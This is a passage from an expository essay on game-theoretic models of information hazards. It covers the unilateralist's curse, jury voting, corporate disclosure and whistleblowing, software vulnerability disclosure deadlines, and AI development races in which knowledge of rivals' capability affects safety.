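So rational people avoid near-certain publication, but 15 of them still make more mistakes on average than one person deciding alone, because they all have to follow the same plan. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that the best plan such people can share is always an equilibrium, and noted that they might do better with different roles. Letting one chosen person decide, for example, is also an equilibrium, because nobody else can improve the result by publishing.

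Armstrong also found that if the best shared plan involves chance, one person can change their own probabilities without affecting the expected result. With 15 people, someone with a favourable impression loses nothing by always publishing, as long as the other 14 stick to the planned 15% chance. Nobody therefore has a positive reason to keep to the plan, and the group does worse if several people drift toward always publishing.

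### How far the correction goes

The need to randomize comes from allowing only two kinds of impression. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let each juror's impression vary continuously in strength. The jurors then vote by a cutoff, much like the thresholds of 0.54 and 1, which under mild conditions is the best rule they can share. If the verdict must be unanimous, some errors can persist however large the jury is.

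Whether these errors persist depends on how convincing one person's evidence can be. *A Bayesian model of voting in juries* (2002), a short summary of the published version, says that errors vanish in large juries unless the jury must be unanimous and the likelihood ratio is bounded. In the publishing example, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an impression is if the paper is useful than if it is harmful. With only two kinds of impression, this ratio never exceeds 3, so nobody can have evidence strong enough to outweigh the silence of many others.

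With normally distributed errors there is no such limit. Suppose impressions vary in strength, but a person acting on one alone is still right 75% of the time. In equilibrium, a group of 15 people publishes a harmful paper 13% of the time and withholds a useful one 8% of the time, far less than the 43% and 18% in the table. The limits of 42% and 19% therefore apply to weak evidence, and may not apply if one person could have something close to proof.

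Communication makes a bigger difference. Duggan and Martinelli note that with two kinds of impression, a single nonbinding straw poll lets jurors share everything they know. If the 15 people held such a poll, they would all reach the same conclusion about the paper, and it would no longer matter that any of them could publish it. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. But people may not talk enough for this to work. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

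Some evidence suggests that people consider when their own choice would affect the outcome. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six faced a decision like a jury's. When the rule required unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory explained individual votes well but group decisions less well. People with a dangerous finding face a harder problem than these participants, because they may not know how many others have it or how reliable their own judgment is.

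### Institutions that already hold people back

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, but he thinks it is very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects. Countries usually negotiate over such matters, and share information about costs and benefits as they do.

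He also gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch such problems. Similarly, a market benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

This reply is weaker when applied to publication because nobody can withdraw a weapon design that people have already copied, whereas a company can abandon a drug after a failed trial. The journals' screening works only if it happens before the authors post the paper elsewhere.

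Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated activities and small risks of extreme harm. He cites research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Its defenders relied on review procedures designed for ordinary science. Such disasters are rare, so people have little data and disagree widely about the risk. In the model, this disagreement means larger errors, which can make even a very harmful finding likely to be published. With five people, a finding worth −3 is published less than 1% of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, but 58% of the time if it is 3.

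### The historical record

Bostrom and his coauthors concede that the principle of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. Dissenters brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

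*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses this objection, noting that a 2013 draft of the paper acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. It also lists others who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. People already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, so the essay argues that a general rule of deference would be one more obstacle to progress.

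Bostrom and his coauthors reply that people may remember successes more easily than failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. A reader commenting on the essay adds that many of those who declined to leak the papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. If so, they did not share Ellsberg's goals, and their silence was not the independent judgment about the common good that the model requires.

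Still, the objection limits the principle, because if fear already keeps people quiet, the unilateralist's curse may push a group closer to the right amount of disclosure, and further caution would make things worse. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" accepts this but argues that science now rewards originality and being first, so scientists may face less pressure to hold back than they once did.

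The essay accepts that people should be cautious about sharing weapons technology, but says that they already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb article and Rotblat's decision both count against this. In each case, as Bostrom and his coauthors tell it, someone helped spread knowledge about nuclear weapons because they believed it was in the public interest.

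### When people make the same mistake

The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, but colleagues often read the same papers and trust the same experts. If five people relied on the same risk assessment and made exactly the same error, they would all publish or all stay quiet, and the chance that they published a finding worth −1 would be 16%, the same as for one person.

Suppose instead that half the variance in each person's error is shared and half is private. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is then about 41%, compared with 58% for independent errors. But averaging their estimates also works less well, because it doesn't remove the shared error. A group that averaged would publish the finding about 10% of the time instead of 1.3%.

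They also make it harder to know how much weight to give a majority. Another comment on the essay describes a hypothetical population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% reach the opposite conclusion from many different starting points. The larger group may provide less independent evidence than the smaller one. The commenter suggests people should form opinions independently but act together, since a vote is most informative when nobody has pressured the voters to agree.

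### The same problem with a veto

If any one person can block an action, the group will act too rarely. Bostrom and his coauthors illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has a similar power over most resolutions, though vetoes often reflect national interests as well as disagreements about the common good.

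Suppose that, to guard against reckless publication, a committee of five reviews dangerous papers and any member can block one. If the members make the same errors as before, the committee almost never releases a finding worth −1. But it blocks a finding worth 1 about 58% of the time, the same rate at which five people acting separately would publish one worth −1.

The same adjustment applies in reverse when each reviewer has a veto. With four reviewers, each should block a paper only if they estimate its value to be below −1. A committee that decides by majority vote does not need this adjustment. With five members, it releases a finding worth −1 about 3% of the time and blocks a finding worth 1 equally often.

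## When revealing or concealing a danger pays the person who knows

The five lock researchers all wanted what was best for the lock owners, but someone who knows of a danger may care more about profit or about staying out of prison.

For people who gain by revealing or concealing a danger, it matters whether their information is about a danger or is itself dangerous. A company that learns its hair spray may cause cancer has information about a danger. Customers who hear of it can protect themselves, and nobody gains a new way to hurt them, so the news is a hazard mainly to the company. Instructions for breaking into a computer are themselves dangerous, because a reader can use them. The classic economic models of disclosure deal only with information about a danger.

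### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a product harms each buyer by 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and buyers will pay 10 minus the harm they expect. The company knows the harm and can prove it for free, and buyers know this. The company can stay silent but can't lie.

If every company kept quiet, buyers would expect harm of 1.5 and pay 8.5. A company with a harmless product would rather prove it and charge 10, and one whose product does harm of 1 would rather prove it and charge 9. Buyers would then realise that a silent company's product does harm of 2 or 3, so they would pay 7.5. A company whose product does harm of 2 would then gain by proving it and charging 8. That leaves only the product that does harm of 3, which sells for 7 whether or not the company admits the harm.

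Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It doesn't require a disclosure law, but proof must be cheap. If proving the harm cost 0.6, a company with harm of 2 would stay quiet, because proof would raise its price by only 0.5.

Companies know that people infer hidden dangers from what companies do as well as from their silence. *Collective Silence and Individual Voice* (Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese, 2002) describes firms that sold hair-care aerosols containing vinyl chloride. Because everyone knew the alternatives cost more, the firms decided that if they switched, regulators and potential litigants would infer that they had discovered a health risk, so they didn't switch.

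### How possible ignorance restores silence

Unravelling also requires buyers to be sure that the company knows the harm. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can still conceal the harm if buyers think it might not know and an ignorant company cannot prove its ignorance.

Suppose the company knows the harm only half the time. Buyers who meet silence can't tell whether it is ignorant or hiding something. If informed companies disclose harms of 0 and 1 and hide 2 and 3, there is a probability of ½ that a company is silent from ignorance, with an average harm of 1.5, and a probability of ¼ that it is silent by choice, with an average harm of 2.5. The expected harm after silence is therefore:

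(½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 2.5) / ¾ = 1.83

A silent company can charge 8.17. A company whose product does harm of 1 does better to prove it and charge 9, while one whose product does harm of 2 would get only 8 by proving it. No informed company gains by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium. The ignorant companies lose money because buyers assume their products do harm of 1.83, when the average is 1.5.

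Silence protects a company less as buyers become more confident that companies know the harm. If more than two thirds of companies are informed, a company with harm of 2 discloses it. A company with harm of 3 stays silent as long as buyers see any chance that it doesn't know. When 90% are informed, buyers expect a silent company's harm to be 2.54 on average, which is still less than 3.

An ignorant company also has a reason to test its product. In the original example, testing in secret lowers buyers' expected harm from 1.83 to an average of 1.17, because the company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If tests cost less than that difference, every company would test, buyers would no longer attribute silence to ignorance, and companies would again be under pressure to disclose. But Parson and his coauthors point out that a court may hold a company liable for harm done while it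 knew of a risk and did nothing, which can make it safer not to test.

*Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) finds that a player gains from being able to hide a harmful move, but that both sides do worse as the opponent becomes more convinced that the player can hide it.

### Secrets that several parties share

The company in Dye's model decides alone whether to disclose what it knows. If several firms know about the same danger, any one of them can reveal it, as any one researcher could under the unilateralist's curse, but here each firm has its own interests. Parson and colleagues call these situations information games. Speaking usually has almost no direct effect on the speaker, who gains or loses through how other people react.

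Suppose first that the group as a whole benefits from silence. With two parties, the situation can take three familiar forms. The table gives one party's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Both stay silent | It speaks alone | Only the other speaks | Both speak | Equilibria without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both speak |
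| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both stay silent, or both speak |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Exactly one speaks |

An assurance game arises if the first few revelations do most of the damage and the last people to hold out suffer most. For example, once nearly all the members of a conspiracy have confessed, the prosecutor can focus entirely on the rest. A game of chicken arises if speaking earns a reward that runs out, such as immunity for the first witness. A prisoner's dilemma requires both features, and Parson and colleagues suspect it is relatively uncommon, even though it is the best known of the three. If nobody ever gains by speaking, the group keeps its secret without effort.

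In an assurance game, a party stays silent only if it trusts the others to do the same. If the payoffs in the table measure utility, it must think the other party is less than 50% likely to speak. This is harder to satisfy in a large group. Suppose twenty firms share a secret that any one of them can expose, and a firm is 96% sure that each of the other nineteen will stay silent. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nineteen stay silent is only 46%, so the firm does better to speak first. The secret can therefore come out even if all twenty would prefer to keep it. The firms could try to reassure one another, but the conversation might reveal some of what they want to hide.

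Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each party randomly speaks half the time, so the secret stays hidden one time in four.

Real firms rarely have identical interests, and an outsider can try to persuade the one with the least to lose. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest and financially weakest of the American tobacco companies, agreed with state attorneys general to release secret studies of the harms and addictiveness of cigarettes. In 1975 the makers of aerosol products were jointly denying that chlorofluorocarbons, a common propellant, damaged the environment when Johnson's Wax announced that it would stop using them. It used them in only two of its dozens of aerosol products, so it gained good publicity at little expense.

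A group can try to buy the silence of the member most likely to talk, but this works only if few members are tempted. Suppose silence is worth 5 to each of five firms, and a regulator's offer would give the first firm to speak 6 instead. If only one firm has the evidence, the other four can pay it slightly more than 1 to keep quiet. If all five have it, each needs at least 6 to stay silent, or 30 in total, but silence is worth only 25 to the group. Punishing informers tends to work best when members are alike. Until the early 1990s, residents of Charlestown in Boston were too afraid of local gangs to tell the police about the gangs' crimes.

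In other groups, everyone would benefit if people spoke up, but the first to do so suffer for it. Differences between members help people speak up here. Suppose ten employees know about a hazard at work. One will speak whatever the others do, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second employee also waits for two others, only the first speaks, and suffers alone. *Snitches Get Stitches* describes a similar pattern among Harvey Weinstein's victims. Rumors about him had circulated for years, but few of them spoke publicly until the *New York Times* reported in 2017 that he had paid off at least eight women. Dozens more then came forward.

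### The whistleblower's decision

*Snitches Get Stitches* models the first speaker's position as a game in which Alice decides whether to take her evidence to a reporter, and Tom can try to suppress the story and unmask her. The reporter, the public and a regulator act with fixed probabilities that both players know. The paper uses symbols for its payoffs, so the example below uses invented numbers. It also omits Tom's option of stopping the reporter before publication.

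| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Tom's payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Story suppressed, Alice jailed | −10 | 2 |
| Story suppressed, Alice anonymous | −1 | 0 |
| Story survives, Alice jailed | −4 | −8 |
| Story survives, Alice free | 6 | −10 |

Tom loses 2 if he tries to suppress the story and 1 if he tries to unmask Alice. There is an 80% chance that the reporter believes her, and she gets −1 if he doesn't. Once the story is out, there is a 20% chance that the public sides with Tom, which ends the story, and a 40% chance that the public supports the reporter, which ensures that it survives. Otherwise the public is neutral, and the story survives unless Tom tries to suppress it. If the story survives and Tom unmasks Alice, there is a 60% chance that the regulator keeps her out of jail.

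Backward induction starts with Tom's last decision, whether to unmask Alice. Doing so takes 1 from his payoff. If the story has been killed, unmasking her gains him 2, so he does it. If the story has survived, he has only a 40% chance of jailing her, which is worth 0.8 to him, so he leaves her alone.

He has to decide whether to attempt suppression before he knows how the public will react. Suppression makes a difference only if the public is neutral, when it raises the payoff from −10 to 1. A 40% chance of gaining 11 is worth 4.4, more than the 2 he loses by trying, so he tries. Alice can work this out. If the reporter believes her, she has a 60% chance of −10 and a 40% chance of 6, which averages −3.6. Including the chance that he doesn't believe her, she expects −3.08 from leaking and 0 from staying quiet, so she stays quiet.

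The paper suggests three ways technology could help. The first is to make the source harder to identify. If the effort of unmasking Alice reduced Tom's payoff by 3, he would never do it, and her expected payoff from leaking would be 1.24. The second is to publish so fast that Tom has no time to suppress a story, which would raise her payoff to 2.04. The third is to help reporters and sources trust each other. In this example, that alone would make leaking worse for Alice, because her expected payoff is −3.6 when the reporter believes her.

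Technology can't do much to hide someone who is one of very few suspects. In most of the cases published by a British whistleblowing charity, only a small group knew the information, and sometimes only one person. Retaliation can also take forms that the payoffs don't include. More than 40 British construction firms each paid £3,000 a year for access to a secret blacklist of over 3,000 people, some of whom had reported safety problems.

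A strong regulator can help more. If Alice could take her evidence straight to a regulator who believed her, and Tom could not suppress it, her payoff would be 6, because a 60% chance of protection is enough to deter him. If the chance were 40%, he would unmask her, and her expected payoff would be 0. The researchers who built this model do this themselves. When they find a flaw in a payment system, they tell the banking regulators instead of the banks, which removes the threat of a lawsuit and puts pressure on the industry to fix the problem.

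### What the finder of a software flaw can do

Information about a software flaw is of both kinds. Users need to know that they are exposed, but the details can help an attacker. The simple version of unravelling also fails here, because the finder may be unable to prove the flaw to the public without showing people how to exploit it.

A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to the company that makes the software (the vendor), publish it, sell it or wait. Suppose the reward and credit for reporting are worth 4 to her, a lawsuit would lower her payoff by 6, and publishing anonymously is worth 1. She reports only if she thinks a lawsuit is less than 50% likely. *Snitches Get Stitches* describes researchers facing this kind of choice before about 2005. Vendors might threaten them with expensive lawsuits and leave the flaw unfixed, so anyone who wanted a fix had to post the flaw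 anonymously on a public mailing list. The researcher then got no credit, and the vendor had to hurry out a fix while attackers could already use the flaw.

If a criminal would pay 10 for a security flaw, a reward of 4 for reporting it will be enough only for finders who fear prosecution or care about the victims. Finders rarely gain by waiting for a larger reward. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else will report the flaw first, the reward has to grow by more than 11% a month to make up for the risk.

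### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

The usual compromise is to report the flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets this period and a vendor who then decides when to release a fix. In the model, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the period to speed up the fix. Sometimes the fix then arrives exactly when the period ends.

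Suppose fixing a flaw in t days costs the vendor 3,600/t, so a faster fix costs more. Until the flaw is fixed, attackers who find it on their own do 1 unit of harm a day, and the vendor bears a ninth of that harm. The cost of the fix plus all the harm is 3,600/t + t, which is lowest at 60 days. The vendor considers only the cost of the fix and its own share of the harm, 3,600/t + t/9, which is lowest at 180 days.

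Now suppose publication raises the harm from an unfixed flaw to 4 a day, and the vendor still bears a ninth.

| Publication | Fix arrives | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the fix | Day 180 | 200 |
| Day 120 | Day 120 | 150 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 130 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | 220 |
| Immediately | Day 90 | 400 |

The vendor won't finish the fix in under 90 days even under this pressure, because going faster would cost it more than its share of the harm. A 60-day deadline therefore leaves users exposed to a published flaw for a month, which is worse than having no deadline. Arora and colleagues add that a longer period doesn't always produce a better fix. They also find that a planner can set a shorter period if some users can protect themselves without a fix, although these users can leave everyone else worse off.

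The threat to publish at the deadline also has to be credible. Suppose day 90 arrives and the fix is due on day 100. Publishing now would do 30 units of extra harm, so a finder who cared only about these users would wait. A vendor that expected this would have no reason to hurry. Finders therefore need a way to commit to the deadline, and a record of publishing on time can provide it.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By July 2025 it had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws that were since fixed or newly reported, and had published 95 of them before users had a fix. It allows up to 14 more days if a fix is nearly ready, and Google had granted longer extensions in ten cases. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six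 months and some never came. The team reports that one vendor later responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These comparisons are the team's own and have no control group, so other improvements in the industry may explain part of the change.

Google Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does not meaningfully help attackers, because most reports cover only one step of an attack and anyone able to build the rest could usually have found another way in. But the deadline in the example works because publication makes the flaw more harmful. If publication did no extra harm, the vendor would go back to 180 days unless something else hurt it, such as embarrassment. If bad publicity harmed the vendor by ⅓ a day, it would again meet a 90-day deadline, and users would be no worse off if it missed one. Whether a deadline threatens only the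 vendor or also its users therefore depends on how much attackers learn from the published report.

Whether disclosure is the better choice also depends on what attackers could find without help. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models vendors, users and a hacker, and treats releasing an update as disclosure because the hacker can study the update to find the flaw. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for an unknown flaw takes the hacker little effort. Suppose 30% of users never install an update. Releasing it exposes those users for certain, while withholding it exposes every user if the hacker finds the flaw alone. Releasing the update therefore reduces the expected number of victims only if the hacker had more than a 30% chance of finding the flaw alone.

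### Announcing a flaw before describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It still withholds the technical details until 30 days after a fix, or until day 90 if there is no fix. The change is meant for companies that build products from other companies' components. These companies often delay passing on a fix that the component's maker has already released, and early notice lets them expect one.

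Willis argues that the notices won't help attackers because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. The lock game partly supports this. News of a flaw mattered in that game because the burglar had thought one only 50% likely, whereas someone attacking a phone's operating system would learn little from such news. But an announcement can draw attackers' attention to a product where a skilled team has just found a flaw. The notices limit this risk by staying vague. A typical entry in Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, names only Apple and "Image Frameworks". The list was still growing in November 2026. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

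The team could instead tell the affected companies privately, but by default it doesn't, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower fixes. Private sharing can also leave out regulators. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately objected to a program in which Anthropic's partners kept flaws found by its Mythos model among themselves, because the program excluded most financial supervisors.

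Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and registers a finding without naming the product. It publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic adds its assessment of the flaw's severity after telling the software's maintainers, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. This avoids the problem with the researcher's log, from which the burglar learned which lock to attack. It offers less protection against selective secrecy, because a hash cannot show that Anthropic registered everything it found, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

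Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline has also raised doubts about credibility. About three weeks after the public ledger opened in 2026, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the deadline. By November, Anthropic was publishing details of findings that had passed it.

The deadlines will soon be much shorter. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a disclosure target of 30 days for the two most serious categories and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a fix if that comes sooner. Full technical details generally follow 30 days after the fix. For flaws that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, the same as Project Zero's.

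The vendor example gives one reason for this and one against. If AI tools helped attackers find the same flaws, making each day of secrecy four times as harmful, the best date for a fix would move from day 60 to day 30. But the tools also give maintainers more work, and if the backlog made a fix cost four times as much at any given speed, the best date would move back to day 60. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Some of those reports were recent, so the figures don't show how many fixes will miss a deadline. Anthropic says it will pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, and may allow another 14 days if they are making progress.

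## Races in which knowing a rival's progress changes the risk

News of a competitor's progress can make an accident more likely even though it contains no instructions for causing harm. Competitors decide how careful to be partly based on each other's progress.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits any technology that greatly favors whoever gets there first. In their model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. They call this a special case of an information hazard.

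### How the race works

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

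Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A weak team can overtake any rival by being slightly less careful if μ is 0.1, but recklessness rarely changes who wins if μ is 10.

### Teams that know nothing

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows either capability, and both choose the same safety s. Each then wins half the time.

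If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which loses it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If this comes to more than 1, both teams are completely safe. With μ = e = 1, safety is ½ and the risk of disaster is 50%.

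### Teams that know everything

Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore accepts defeat if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so its safety is Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. The follower loses, but it stays close enough behind that the leader can't safely take more care. When e = 1, the follower takes no precautions.

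The average gap between two such teams is μ/3, so the winner's safety averages μ/(3e) if μ ≤ e. When μ = e = 1, the average is one third and the risk of disaster is 67%, up from 50% when capabilities are unknown. Both risks match the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for n teams, which are 1 − μ/(en) if capabilities are unknown and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if they are public.

The 67% risk is an average over very different races. The risk is only 10% when the leader is 0.9 ahead, but disaster is almost certain when the two teams are almost level.

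### Teams that know only themselves

If a team knows its own capability c but not its rival's, its safety in equilibrium is c/(1 + e), so more capable teams are more careful.

The same check works here. A team with capability c outscores its rival whenever the rival is weaker, which happens with probability c/μ, so lowering its safety by ε loses it εc/μ in expected payoff. Each extra unit of capability adds e/(1 + e) to a team's score, so the change also lets it pass rivals up to ε(1 + e)/e stronger than itself. It meets such a rival with probability ε(1 + e)/(eμ), and beating one is worth ec/(1 + e). The expected gain is the product of these, which is also εc/μ, so no team benefits from changing its safety.

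The winner's capability averages 2μ/3, which makes its average safety 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is no greater than 1 + e. With μ = e = 1 this is one third again. In this example, then, all the damage comes from teams learning their own capability, and learning the rival's as well adds nothing to the average risk. That isn't true in general, as other values of μ and e show:

| μ | e | Capabilities unknown | Private | Public |
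|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous varies. With private knowledge, a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public knowledge, the danger arises when the teams are nearly level, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Public knowledge therefore becomes the more dangerous of the two as μ rises and capability matters more.

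Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know if capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise, though they add that secrecy can make trust harder to build. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that regularly measures its models against its competitors' knows more about where it stands.

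### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think this is too strong, because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the model, with states in place of teams, but make a team's chance of winning depend on its lead in score, d:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−md))

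The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. If m is very large, the model becomes the 2013 model again. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when m is 5 and 98% of the time when m is 20.

Two teams that know they are equally capable abandon all precautions if luck plays no part in the race, because the slightest edge decides it. If luck does play a part, lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by only εm/4. The resulting gain, εmes/4, equals the loss, ε/2, when safety s is 2/(em). If e is 1, the teams take no risk when m is 2 or less.

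The next table compares such a pair with teams 0.5 apart. Both capabilities are public and e is 1.

| Decisiveness | Risk if equally capable | Risk if leader is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% |

Disclosure therefore lowers the risk when rivals discover that they are far apart, because they compete less, but raises it when they discover that they are close, because they cut corners. Discovering that they are level is worse in more decisive races. When m is 10, a gap of 0.5 leaves more risk than it does in a race without luck, because the follower takes few precautions and sometimes wins.

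Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on m. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below about 6 and safer when m is above that.

The switch happens because public knowledge leaves the two scores nearly equal, and luck weakens the reward for cutting corners most when the scores are close. With private knowledge the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck barely changes what anyone does.

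Their example makes disclosure look less hazardous than the 2013 paper did, but its parameters lie almost exactly on the boundary where disclosure and private knowledge are equally risky. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% under both, so any extra danger from disclosure above m = 6 must fade again as luck disappears. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the extra danger remains, and the risk is 33% under private knowledge and 42% under public knowledge. Compared with private knowledge, disclosure is therefore most likely to do harm when the race is decisive, capability matters a lot and the rivals are bitter enemies, and most likely to help when progress is still uncertain.

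### Two historical races

Early work on the atomic bomb fits this account of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending rose steeply, and the United States later carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

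The paper's example of rivals who discover that they are close is the space race. Before October 1957, each superpower knew that the other had a satellite program, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and was in no hurry. After Sputnik was launched, President Eisenhower made the American program a priority again, and it put a satellite in orbit four months later.

These cases are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. A government that becomes more confident of success has reason to spend more even without a rival, and the model leaves out the embarrassment that Sputnik caused the United States.

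### Would a team reveal its own capability?

Both papers compare outcomes when everyone's capability is unknown, private or public, but neither examines who would choose to disclose their capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that question to future research. The 2013 model can be used to answer it in at least one case, where μ = e = 1 and there is no luck.

If e is 1, losing is worth nothing, so a team's payoff is its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. The race then has the same structure as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. A team's capability corresponds to the item's value to a bidder, its score to the bid, and its safety to the winner's profit.

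If both teams keep their capabilities secret, a team with the highest possible capability, 1, chooses a safety of ½ and always wins, for a payoff of 0.5. If it proves its capability to its rival and still chooses ½, any rival with a capability above ½ knows that a score just over ½ will win, so the strong team wins only half the time and gets 0.25. It can be sure of winning only by cutting its safety to ¼, which also gives a payoff of 0.25. In equilibrium, it picks a safety at random between ¼ and ½, and its expected payoff is 0.25.

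The same is true at every level of capability c. If its rival stays silent, a team expects c²/2 from staying silent too and c²/4 from revealing its capability, so mutual silence is an equilibrium. Buyers reward a company that proves its product harmless, but a rival uses what a team reveals to work out how much risk it has to take.

Disclosure by one team is also bad for everyone else a disaster would affect, because it raises the risk from 67% to about 72%, averaged over all capabilities. The disclosing team's expected payoff falls from 0.167 to 0.083, while its rival's rises to 0.201.

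Before they learn their capabilities, both teams would favor the safest rule, provided it binds them both. If the winner succeeds, the two payoffs add up to 2 − e, whichever team wins. Since the teams have equal prospects at that stage, each expects (2 − e)/2 times the winner's average safety. With μ = e = 0.5, moving from private to public knowledge would lower the risk from 78% to 67%, so both teams would gain from an agreement to disclose.

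The case for silence also depends on every team having to take part. With e = 1, a follower has nothing to lose by gambling. But if racing were expensive and a follower could save money by dropping out, a strong team might want to prove its strength to scare rivals off. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as demonstrations that could deter a rival.

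### Claims that a rival cannot check

So far, disclosing a capability has meant proving it. If the strong team could announce a capability without proof and be believed, it would claim to be weak. A rival who thought the strong team's capability was 0 would aim for a score barely above 0, and the strong team could beat that with almost complete safety. Because every team would like to make this claim, the rival has no reason to believe it.

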